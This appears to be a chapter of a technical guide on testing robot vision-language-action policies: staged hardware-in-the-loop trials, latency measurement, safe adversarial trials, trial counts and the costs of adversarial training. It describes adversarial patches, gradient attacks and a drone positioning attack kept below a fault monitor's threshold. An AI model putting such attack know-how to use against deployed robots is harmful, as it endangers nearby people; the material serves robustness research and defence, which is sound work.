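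## Hardware-in-the-loop tests and physical trials

A team doesn't have to go straight from a simulator to a moving arm. It can replace the simulated parts of the system with real ones in stages, so that a new failure probably comes from the part that has just become real. There are five common stages:

| Test | What runs | What becomes visible | What remains simulated or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
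| Model alone | The policy on stored images | Changes in the predicted actions | All consequences of an action |
| Software in the loop | The policy program, connected to a simulator | Closed-loop behaviour, mismatched interfaces, the effect of an assumed delay | Robot computer, cameras, motors, contact |
| Hardware in the loop | The robot's own computer, sometimes with its motors or cameras, connected to a simulator | Real timing, dropped frames, quantised weights, memory limits | Whatever the rig replaces, usually the scene |
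| Guarded cell | The complete robot behind a fence | Actuator limits, contact force, printed patches, emergency-stop behaviour | People and the variety of a working day |
| Supervised operation | The complete robot at its job, with someone watching | Real goods, staff, changing daylight, network traffic | Most rare events and attacks |

An actuator limit is a speed or force that the motors can't exceed, so the arm may not follow the path the policy commands. When a failure first appears in the guarded cell, the team should try to reproduce it at an earlier stage, where a rerun takes little effort and nothing breaks.

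### Software in the loop

In a software-in-the-loop test, the policy program exchanges messages with a simulator as it would with a robot. In *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), the simulator sends camera images and joint states to a policy server over HTTP and carries out the commands the server returns. This is enough to expose mistakes such as swapped cameras or an angle sent in degrees to a controller that uses radians.

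The simulator has to include the policy's delay. In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), for example, a simulated car keeps its previous steering and braking command until the measured inference time has passed.

Testers should also combine delay with changes to the scene. *When Delay Meets Drift* ran the VLA π0.5 in LIBERO and counted a safety violation when the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 centimetres or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons. These are the violation rates, with 200 episodes per combination:

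| Camera | No delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Turned by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

If the two effects simply added up, the last figure would be 25%. A delay of 200 milliseconds already pushed the rate 16.5 percentage points above the sum of the separate effects. π0.5 takes longer than that, 221 milliseconds per chunk, on the consumer graphics card used in the experiment. A team that tested camera shifts only on a fast computer, and delay only in the usual scene, would have missed most of the danger.

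VicOne's free extension for Nvidia's Isaac Sim, released in August 2026, belongs at this stage. According to The Robot Report, developers load their own robot model and task, run prepared attack scenarios, and see whether the robot deviates from its task or leaves its operating boundaries. They can repeat the scenarios after every change to the model or software, which makes the extension a convenient regression test, particularly for a company with no security staff.

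The quality of the scenarios is much harder to judge, because the announcement gives no comparison with real robots, detection rate or false alarm rate. It gives the most detail about checks for vision-language models that interpret a scene, so a developer would need to find out how well the extension covers a policy that outputs motion directly. The free tool also leads to a paid assessment service. Before relying on the tool, a team could load a policy with a planted fault and see whether any scenario reveals it. Even if a policy passes every scenario, the real computer, cameras and motors remain untested.

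### The robot's own computer

Hardware-in-the-loop tests often start with the computer because developers change the model to make it fit. They quantise the weights, which means storing each one with fewer bits. Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeVLN*, did this with a navigation model of 8 billion parameters and a small robot computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They measured success in a simulator on a separate processor, and speed on the robot computer:

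| Weights | Success in simulation | Time per step on the robot computer |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 57.7% | 14.0 s |
| 8-bit | 57.0% | Out of memory after 8 steps |
| 4-bit, standard software | 57.5% | 21.2 s |
| 4-bit, specialised software | 57.3% | 0.67 s |
| 2-bit | 46.0% | 21.8 s |

The 8-bit version looks fine when tested only in simulation. The two 4-bit versions succeed about equally often, but one takes over 30 times as long per step, so the software that runs the model matters as much as the size of its weights.

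Jonna and colleagues ran all the simulations on one type of processor because identical models diverge on different types once they run in a closed loop. Presumably, tiny rounding differences change an action, which then changes the next image. Passing a test on a workstation therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will pass on the robot. *AdaVLA* (2026) reports that a full benchmark can take up to 12 hours on a robot computer, so it measures success rates on a server and checks only some of the tasks on the robot computer. For adversarial tests, the subset run on the robot computer should include the worst attacks, since a patch optimised on the original weights may not affect the quantised weights equally.

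Model size is a poor guide to speed. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on two computers suitable for robots, and the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in latency on either machine. On one computer, a single call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, and only 10 of 19 configurations produced actions at the 20 per second that LIBERO's controller uses. This criterion is lenient, because a model that outputs 50 actions at once can take up to 2.5 seconds per call and still meet it, even though the arm can't respond to anything new during the call.

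### Measuring the whole delay

The model often accounts for less than half of the delay. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured a two-armed robot that runs π0.5:

| Part of the chain | Average delay |
|---|---|
| From the actual image to the camera's timestamp | 17.7 ms |
| From the timestamp to the computer | 32.8 ms |
| Model | 61.6 ms |
| From command to motion | 15.3 ms |

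These delays add up to about 127 milliseconds, excluding network transfer and queueing. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels over 6 centimetres in that time. Wu and colleagues also reduced the model's share to 22 milliseconds, which makes the model 2.8 times as fast but shortens the total delay by only about 31%.

For these measurements, the robot moved its joints back and forth in a regular rhythm next to a screen that displayed the time. The camera filmed both the screen and a marker on the gripper. By comparing the displayed time, the marker's motion and the logged commands, Wu and colleagues separated the individual delays. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) describes a simpler method for the camera alone. The camera films a screen that shows the current time as a QR code, and

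$$l_{\text{camera}} = t_{\text{received}} - t_{\text{displayed}} - l_{\text{display}},$$

where $l_{\text{display}}$ is the screen's own delay.

Acceptable delay varies between robots. The real-robot policies in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, but became jerky and much less successful when inference alone took 60 milliseconds. In simulation, the small car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) stayed on its route with 300 milliseconds of delay. The physical car drives at 0.15 metres per second, so it travels only 4.5 centimetres in that time.

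If the policy runs on a remote server, the tester should disrupt the network. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) uses a standard Linux tool to delay the video and the control commands separately, and can also vary the delays and drop packets. Its vehicle checks the age of each image and stops safely if the images are too old. A robot arm needs the same check, and the test should include cutting the connection entirely. If the connection fails just after a one-second chunk of actions arrives and the controller executes the whole chunk, an arm moving at half a metre per second will travel another half a metre.

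### Supplying camera images

A rig for a vision policy has to supply realistic images from every camera, on time and consistent with each other, whereas a rig for a conventional motor controller has to supply only a few numbers, such as joint angles. At 30 images per second, that leaves 33 milliseconds for each image. A simulator can slow its clock when the graphics fall behind, but not with a real robot in the loop, because gravity and momentum still act on the robot in real time.

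The simplest test replays recorded images. Jonna and colleagues kept their robot still and, in every configuration, fed it the same 89 frames from a real drive, so differences in speed, energy and memory had to come from the computer and software. However, replay can't measure success, because the policy's actions don't affect the next image.

Another option is to let a real robot move through a virtual scene. Guerra, Tal and colleagues (2019), in *FlightGoggles*, flew a drone in an empty room, tracked its position with motion-capture cameras and rendered what it would have seen among obstacles. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, test learned drone policies this way after testing them in a second simulator and before real flights. They render 30 images per second. *Agilicious* (2023) reports that rendering adds 13 milliseconds at a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels and 22 milliseconds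 at full HD. Guerra and colleagues also put a person in a separate room and rendered that person into the drone's view, so the drone could react to human movement without being able to hit anyone.

Pant, Lin and colleagues (2024) used such a rig in *MIXED-SENSE* to attack a drone's satellite positioning. Faking satellite signals outdoors would disrupt other users, so they sent false positions to a drone flying indoors. The drone drifted off course and crashed without triggering its failsafe, because the attack stayed below the fault monitor's threshold. Their rig had a delay of about 27 milliseconds, and they added 73 to match the 100 milliseconds of a typical receiver. Matching the delay this way works only if the rig is faster than the sensor it replaces. The camera that Wu and colleagues measured has a delay of about 50 milliseconds, so a rig with the rendering times in *Agilicious* could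 probably replace it if tracking and image transfer are also fast.

Virtual scenes suit drones better than robot arms because virtual objects can't exert force on real hardware. This hardly matters for a drone, which should avoid touching anything, but a gripper can't grasp a virtual box.

For an arm, it usually makes more sense to keep the real objects and edit the live camera stream. In *PASA-KV* (2026), a program pasted a digital patch into the head camera's current image each time the policy computed new actions, and left the wrist camera's image unchanged. The arm, objects and contact were real, but the patch had the same limits as one pasted into a simulator's images. Clean trials should pass through the same editing program with the patch switched off. Otherwise, the extra delay rather than the patch may cause the attacked trials to fail.

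A screen in front of a real camera also tests the lens and the camera's processing, but the screen adds delay and limits brightness. Other parts of a rig can add delay too. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) linked a cyclist on one test bench to a car on another and measured a delay of about 200 milliseconds for the front-brake signal. In *From Code to Road* (2026), steering and acceleration commands go out every 20 milliseconds, but the camera takes only five images per second, so the newest image can be 200 milliseconds old before any processing starts.

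### Running an adversarial trial safely

The guarded cell needs an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the policy, its computer or the network under attack. At the start of each session, the team should trigger it with the arm moving at its highest permitted speed and carrying its heaviest load, and measure the stopping distance. They should also check whether the gripper drops its load, and whether the arm, when restarted, carries out actions left over from an action chunk generated before the stop.

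An operator with a stop button is only a backup. The small-car paper cites 0.7 to 1.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and brake. If an operator takes as long, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 35 to 75 centimetres before it begins to slow down. The fence, the floor scanner and limits on speed and force therefore have to provide most of the protection. The speed and force limits belong in the conventional controller, where the policy can't change them.

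For the warehouse arm, a sensible sequence would be:

1. Run the policy on attacked images with the motors off, and check where the commanded path leads.
2. Run it slowly with empty boxes and nothing else within reach.
3. Raise the speed in steps until it matches normal operation.
4. Add the instrumented dummy on the workers' side, with people outside the fence throughout.

Low speed makes a trial safer but changes the result. *FalconGym* (2025) limited its drone to 1 metre per second because the flight area was only 6 by 6 metres. A slower robot takes more images per centimetre of travel and has more time to correct an error, so a failure rate measured at low speed may not hold at working speed. Force limits also change the result. If the controller stops the arm at the limit, the recorded peak force doesn't show how hard the arm would have pressed, so the team should record "stopped by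 limit" as a separate outcome.

Every trial also needs the same starting conditions. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) stored 50 arrangements of objects and restored the right one before every rollout. In the example report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), an evaluator matched each scene by eye using an image-overlay tool. After a collision, the team should also check the cameras and gripper, because an attack that knocks the overhead camera two degrees out of alignment would otherwise spoil the clean trials that follow.

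Operators should run clean and attacked trials in random order. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a good method, in which the operator runs every version in random order from one starting arrangement before moving to the next, without knowing which version is running. Changes in light, wear and the operator's attention then affect all versions about equally. If all the clean trials take place in the morning and all the attacked ones in the afternoon, testers may mistake the effect of changing sunlight for the effect of the attack.

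Blinding is harder with a printed label, because the operator can see it. A control label of the same size with a similar pattern helps, as does having a second person score the trials from video with the label masked. With an edited camera stream, a computer can switch the patch on and off without anyone in the room knowing. Sensors record force and zone entries, so scoring these takes little judgement. The team should decide beforehand how to count trials that the operator stops, since a nervous operator who stops mainly attacked trials could otherwise remove the worst results.

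Supervised operation is useful for testing the robot under ordinary variation in conditions, but it is unsuitable for physical attacks because staff are nearby. The log should record every supervisor intervention as a possible failure, even if the arm might have recovered on its own.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a robot fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

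$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is at most 0.05. One failure raises the required number to 473, and two raise it to 628. At two minutes per trial, including the reset, 299 trials take about ten hours. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, or more than a year of continuous testing, so physical trials alone can't establish the very low rates that matter for serious injuries.

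Comparing two conditions takes more trials than many people expect. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. The factor 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference:

| Success rates to distinguish | Trials per condition |
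|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |

*Physical AI* gives the same figure of 356. With 300 rollouts per label, as in the warehouse example, a team would detect a drop from 95% to 90% only about 64% of the time, so a cautious team would run more.

Ten trials per condition, as in *PASA-KV*, are enough to show that an attack makes a reliable robot fail almost every time. But they would detect a difference between success rates of 40% and 60% only about 13% of the time. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty of a success rate near 50% at about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials, and advises at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that evaluations of robot manipulation often use only 10 to 60 trials and don't report whether the comparison is statistically valid. *Learning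 Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a warning from a robotics team at the Toyota Research Institute that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". That team runs 50 hardware trials per task, policy and condition.

A sequential test can save trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when the evidence is sufficient. *Physical AI* says this can save up to 32%. The test needs stricter thresholds than an ordinary test, which would produce too many false alarms if stopped as soon as the result looked good. Graded scores can save more, because "the arm dropped the box just above the tote" contains more information than "failed". In one comparison in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, such scores reduced the trials needed from 80 to 18. The paired-trial correction can also help if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well.

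All these numbers assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which robots work through several jobs without a reset, warns that each job depends on the state left by earlier ones, so the unit to count is the whole run. A common approximation for trials in groups of $m$ is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same group. For 300 trials in ten sessions of 30, a correlation of only 0.05 reduces the effective number to about 122. If none of them fails, the upper bound is then about 2.4%, not 1%. Similarly, 300 attempts with one box say little about other boxes.

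### Trials chosen by an adversary

The everyday failure rate is an average over conditions:

$$F = \sum_c w_c f_c,$$

where $w_c$ is how often condition $c$ occurs in normal work and $f_c$ is the failure rate in that condition. A red team looks for the condition with the largest $f_c$ and pays no attention to $w_c$. In the trials of Majumdar and colleagues, for example, one policy failed about 35% of the time normally and about 90% with a different table height. If the table had that height on 2% of working days, the everyday failure rate would be 0.98 × 35% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 36%. More trials at the wrong height would give a more precise estimate of the 90% but would not bring it any closer to 36%.

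To estimate how often a robot fails in normal work, a team needs trials with randomly drawn conditions, separate from its adversarial search. The team could correct for how the search chose conditions if it knew how often each one occurs in normal work and how likely the search was to pick it. The search doesn't provide those probabilities, because it keeps changing the conditions until something fails.

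That everyday rate doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who can put the one harmful label on every box.

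## Adversarial training and what it costs

Once trials confirm that an attack works on the real arm, the team has to repair the policy. The most direct repair is adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst perturbed inputs that a search can find within a set limit. In the first robot experiments, this reduced ordinary performance so much that the researchers advised against it. Their later data and newer work on VLAs suggest that the loss has shrunk, but most of the VLA tests used random disturbances, which are much easier to withstand than an attack.

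### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to make its average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training first replaces every input with the worst one nearby:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\mu\|\le\varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x_i+\mu),\, y_i\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input such as a camera image, $y_i$ is the correct output, $f_\theta$ is the network and $L$ measures the error. The attack adds a change $\mu$ no larger than $\varepsilon$, a limit that usually applies to each colour value separately. On the common scale from 0 to 255, $\varepsilon = 2$ allows every value to change by up to 2, which people can't see.

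The inner maximum is a small attack that the program repeats for every batch of training data. The fast gradient sign method does it in one step:

$$\mu = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error, and the method moves every value in that direction by the full limit $\varepsilon$. An iterative version takes $k$ steps of size $\varepsilon/k$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent can take larger steps because it brings the result back within the limit after each one. Each step needs another gradient computation, so training with $k$ steps takes roughly $k+1$ times as long as standard training.

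The search matters because an optimised change can affect a network's output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose that the output is a weighted sum of the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 colour image, and that all weights have the same size $w$. Moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the output by $196{,}608\,w\varepsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically add up to $\sqrt{196{,}608}\,w\varepsilon$, or about $443\,w\varepsilon$. The optimised change is therefore about 443 times as strong. The ratio will be different for a real network, but a policy that copes with random noise may still fail under attack.

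In reinforcement learning, the opponent can disturb the robot's body instead of its camera image. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced this training in 2017 as robust adversarial reinforcement learning. One policy learns to push a simulated robot in the most disruptive way, while the other learns to complete the task despite the pushes. This requires a simulator or a robot that can practise, because recorded demonstrations don't show what would have happened after a push.

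### Training a robot never to drive into an obstacle

A limit on colour values doesn't express what an operator actually wants, such as "never drive forward when something is right in front of you". Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, therefore extended the method to safety domains. A safety domain $D_j$ is a set of inputs for which the designer specifies an acceptable output $z_j$. Training then minimises

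$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\left(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\right) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j} L\left(z_j, f_\theta(x)\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary training error. The second is the worst error in each of the $k$ domains, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If each domain is the neighbourhood of one training image, the second term is the loss used in ordinary adversarial training.

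Their test robot follows a person at about one metre. One network uses the camera image to recognise hand gestures that switch this behaviour on and off. Another converts a laser scan of 541 distances into one of seven movements, three of which go forward. At safety level 1, the robot must not move forward if three neighbouring laser rays measure less than 20 centimetres, even if the other rays measure anything up to 3 metres. At level 2, a single ray that short is enough. Level 3 is the same as level 2, except that the other rays can measure up to 4 metres.

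A gradient search might miss the worst scan in a domain, so Lechner and colleagues used interval bound propagation for the laser network. This method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $2a - b$ lies between −1 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains every possible output. The range can be too wide because the method doesn't track how quantities are related. For example, it would put $a - a$ between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

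The team tried each laser network in seven scenarios with the real robot:

| Safety level | Accuracy on held-out scans | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without safety training passed every test, but a manipulated scan could make it drive forward when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The other networks provably could not do this for any scan in their domains.

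The level 3 network had probably stopped driving forward. Its accuracy on the training scans was 57.3%. The seven movements are about equally common in the data, so a network that never went forward but got the other four movements right would score 4/7, or 57.1%. Such a network would keep its safety guarantee but be useless for following anyone. The smaller drop from seven scenarios to five is less certain, because if each scenario was run once and two of the 14 runs failed at random, both failures would come from the same network almost half the time.

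The gesture network had adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method:

| Limit $\varepsilon$ in training | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on normal validation images | Misread gestures in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

Adversarial training raised the number of misread gestures to 18 but made this network hardly any more robust. The network classified 32.5% of attacked images correctly, fewer than a program that always answered "no command" would have, since about 45% of the images show no command. One likely reason is that the team retrained only the last few layers, which left the earlier visual features as vulnerable as before.

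### Where the errors appear

Average accuracy doesn't show how a robot will misbehave, so Lechner and colleagues distinguish three patterns of error. They count an output as wrong if its error exceeds a threshold $\eta$.

- A **transient error** is a wrong output for one input when all the inputs close to it give correct outputs.
- A **systematic error** affects every input, like a steering command that is always too far to the left.
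- A **conditional error** affects one region of inputs. The average error is above $\eta$ inside the region and below it elsewhere.

A moving robot can often correct one wrong steering command at the next step, but one misread gesture can switch the robot on. The misread gestures in the experiments were spread across the scenarios, as transient errors would be. The laser network's failures were conditional. The networks at stricter levels also failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed, and the level 1 and 2 networks failed only while driving forward, which the safety domains restrict.

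The paper also has a theorem about conditional errors. If $D$ is the union of all safety domains, then after training

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L \mid x\in D\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[L \mid x\notin D\right].$$

In the proof, training continues until the worst error in any domain is at most $\delta$, so the average error inside the domains is also at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that the total training error stays at or above $\delta$ and that the error on new data is no lower than on the training data. The average error outside the domains is therefore at least $\delta$. The theorem also assumes that the domains are bounded and that their labels never contradict the training data.

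This result follows almost directly from its assumptions. It compares one network's performance in two regions, so it doesn't show that safety training made the network worse in the outer region. To reach that conclusion, Lechner and colleagues also assume that errors on distant inputs don't influence each other and that retraining alone doesn't change the expected error. The robot trials provide better evidence than the theorem does that safety training reduces performance.

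### The follow-up with 456 models

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, checked whether newer techniques had reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training. They trained 456 models for three tasks: recognising gestures, following a person by laser and driving a simulated car. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of small tiles) and adversarial weight perturbation, which also adds harmful noise to the network's weights during training. They concluded that this loss still outweighed the techniques' improvements by an order of magnitude.

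Their own gesture results don't all fit this conclusion. This time the team retrained all layers, and the attack could change each colour value by up to 8:

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Normal | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ResNet50, an older design | Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| Large vision transformer | Normal | 20.8% | 85.9% |
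| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 8$, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

The network in the last row was 3 points more accurate on normal images than the same network with normal training, although over five training runs that gain could be chance. It was 5.2 points less accurate than the best normally trained network, a modest loss for going from almost no resistance to 89.7%.

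This row supports only limited conclusions. It is the best of 42 combinations of network and training. The accuracy under attack comes from validation images collected with the training data, while the accuracy on normal images comes from 459 images the team collected separately. Because the image sets differ, the two columns can't be subtracted from each other, and the network could score higher under attack. The attack was a single iterative method, and a longer search might have found more errors. Nobody reported running this network on the robot.

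Whether 5.2 points is too much depends on how common attacks are. Let $c_0$ and $a_0$ be the success rates of the normal network without and with an attack, and $c_1$ and $a_1$ those of the adversarially trained one. If a share $q$ of all inputs is under attack, adversarial training raises overall success when

$$q \;>\; \frac{c_0-c_1}{(c_0-c_1)+(a_1-a_0)}.$$

With the best networks in the table, this threshold is 5.2/(5.2 + 88.9), or about 5.5%. For ResNet50, whose normally trained version scored 93.5% on normal images and 2.3% under attack, it is about 25%. If a failure under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the 5.5% threshold falls to about 0.6%. These figures are rough because the image sets differ, but they show how adversarial training can be worthwhile for a robot that will be attacked, even if it is a net loss for one that won't be.

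The driving experiment is a stronger argument against the method. The networks learned to steer from images recorded in summer and winter. The team ran each network 100 times in a simulator under each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most normally trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No network adversarially trained with large values of $\varepsilon$ drove safely. Adversarial training made all the networks worse in autumn and at night, which were absent from the training data, especially in autumn. Perhaps the training removed fine visual cues that an attacker could exploit but that the network also needed in an unfamiliar season.

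However, the driving test didn't include the combination that worked for gestures. Its vision transformer had 2 million parameters instead of 304 million and was trained without weight perturbation. The result shows that robustness to attacks can come with less robustness to ordinary change, but not that it has to.

The laser network improved little. Enlarging it from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters gave 78.7% accuracy at safety level 1, compared with 85.2% for a network of that size without safety training. No version with a guarantee reached the 80% accuracy that the earlier robot trials suggested was necessary. Safety-domain training also took 2,000 passes through the data, while normal training took 20.

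### Whether VLAs pay the same price

OpenVLA has about 23 times as many parameters as the largest gesture network. Size was one of the things that helped in 2022, so adversarial training might have smaller downsides for OpenVLA. Two unrelated papers from 2025, both called *RobustVLA*, partly address whether it does.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, perturb both the inputs and the outputs of π0 during training. Their objective is, in simplified form,

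$$\min_\theta\; L(o,A) \;+\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.03} L(o,\,A+\delta) \;+\; \max_{\|\eta\|\le 8/255} L(\omega(o)+\eta,\,A).$$

$L(o,A)$ is π0's usual training error for an observation $o$ and a recorded action $A$. The second term adds the most harmful small error $\delta$ to the action. The third term changes the observation with $\omega$, for example by rotating the image or rewording the instruction, and then adds the most harmful pixel noise $\eta$. The correct action stays the same, so the policy learns to act alike on the original and changed observations. Three steps of gradient search find $\delta$ and $\eta$.

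A selection rule decides which change $\omega$ to use at training step $n$. It picks the one with the highest value of

$$r_n(\omega) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N_n(\omega)}},$$

where $r_n(\omega)$ is the amount by which this change has raised the training error and $N_n(\omega)$ is how often the rule has already chosen it. Training thus concentrates on harmful changes but occasionally retries the others.

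On LIBERO, success without disturbances fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%, while the average over 17 types of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. When the input changes were picked at random, the average was 61.8%, no better than the original model's. The choice of training examples evidently matters more than their variety. The gains varied widely between disturbances. With a tenth of the pixels corrupted, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, but when something pushed the arm, it rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

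The trade-off reappears when the training attack gets stronger. Doubling the limit on $\delta$ lowered the success rate without disturbances to 93.9% and left the average success rate under action noise unchanged at about 53%.

On a real arm, both versions completed every undisturbed attempt after training on 25 demonstrations per task. In one task with added disturbances, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time and the new version 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65% and 95%, so additional ordinary demonstrations closed only part of the gap.

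Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the other *RobustVLA*, start from OpenVLA-OFT and let it practise in simulation. They add two penalties to a standard reinforcement learning objective:

$$L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\|\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\|^2,\,G\right)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mu_\theta(s)-\mu_{\text{old}}(s)\|^2\right].$$

The first penalty, capped at $G$, is large when a small change in the observation $s$ strongly affects the probability of action $a$. The second is large when the average action $\mu_\theta(s)$ is far from the previous policy's average action, so it discourages abrupt changes during training. One variant also increases the noise in the simulator as the policy improves.

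With rotated images and noisy actions together, this variant succeeded 82.1% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the original model. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone, which reached 78.2% without the penalties or added noise. The paper doesn't report success rates without disturbances, so it doesn't show how much, if at all, the robustness training lowered them. The first penalty acts on the language model's internal features because computing it for every pixel would take too much memory, so it doesn't directly limit the effect of a patch on the image.

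Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, address the trade-off between robustness and precision by training for each in a separate stage. They argue that normal inputs require attention to fine detail while disturbed inputs require the policy to disregard some of it, so training on both at once pulls the parameters in opposite directions. The first stage trains on disturbed instructions and then on disturbed images, starting with mild changes. The second uses only normal data to recover precision. They report gains of up to 12.6% for OpenVLA under types of disturbance used in training and 7.8% under new ones. For π0, the corresponding gains were 16.5% and 5.6%. The larger gap for π0 suggests that much of its improvement was specific to the disturbances used in training.

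### Changing the data instead

Liu and colleagues' PerturBot changes the training data rather than using an inner attack. The goal is to keep a policy from succeeding with a shortcut, such as reaching for whatever object is largest in the wrist camera's view. The team inserted distracting objects into wrist images, wrote more specific descriptions of the actions, and added usable pieces of failed or random motion, labeled with what the robot was actually doing.

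On a real arm, success rose from 42% to 84% over the 50 arrangements. Training with generic image noise and missing inputs reached only 44%, and doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations reached 48%. The inserted objects had to stay out of the gripper's path. When the team placed them anywhere in the wrist image, success fell to 40%, because the recorded motion would sometimes have hit the new object and so was no longer correct. Adversarial training can go wrong in the same way if its limit allows changes to the scene that call for a different action.

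This table compares average success in per cent before and after each method, all in simulation:

| Method and model | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Disturbance in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, π0 | 96.0 → 95.5 | 62.6 → 76.6 | 17 preset types |
| Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Not reported | 80.6 → 82.2 | Random image changes |
| Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Not reported | 53.5 → 54.7 | Random action noise |
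| Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Not reported | 69.5 → 82.1 | Rotated images and action noise |
| PerturBot, π0.5, varied scenes in training | 82.7 → 85.6 | 76.8 → 81.9 | Random textures, light and clutter |
| PerturBot, π0.5, only tidy scenes in training | 70.7 → 73.4 | 46.0 → 58.2 | Random textures, light and clutter |

The starting figures for PerturBot come from another team's publication, so differences in the training recipe may account for some of the gain. However, a comparison within the same recipe supports the method, because the 58.2% in the last row falls to 49.8% without the edited wrist images.

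The papers that report both figures don't show the severe trade-off of 2021. π0 lost half a point, and PerturBot improved on both measures. But these results are for ordinary disturbances, so they can't show how much performance a model would lose by being made resistant to an attacker.

As in the paraphrase tests of LIBERO-Plus, a policy can also pass by ignoring the input that changed. When Liu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, the arm picked up a distracting object in only 12% of trials, but it also found the requested object in only 48%. They therefore score a policy on both abilities:

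$$G = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

$R$ measures how much the action changes when it should stay the same, for example after a paraphrase. $S$ measures how much of the required change occurs when the instruction names another object or the target moves. A policy that ignores its input has $R = 0$ and $S = 0$, so its score is 0. Across 36 trained versions, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the absence of shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

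### Noise tests and adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the repair and develops the attack against the repaired model. This is the fair test of a defence, since a real attacker won't keep using a label that has stopped working.

The 2022 gesture tests come closest among these experiments. Lechner and colleagues computed a new attack from each network's own gradients, but they used only one method and didn't try to work around the defence. The guarantees for the laser network are stronger within their domains because they cover every scan there, and so any attack that stays inside, but they don't cover a scan just outside.

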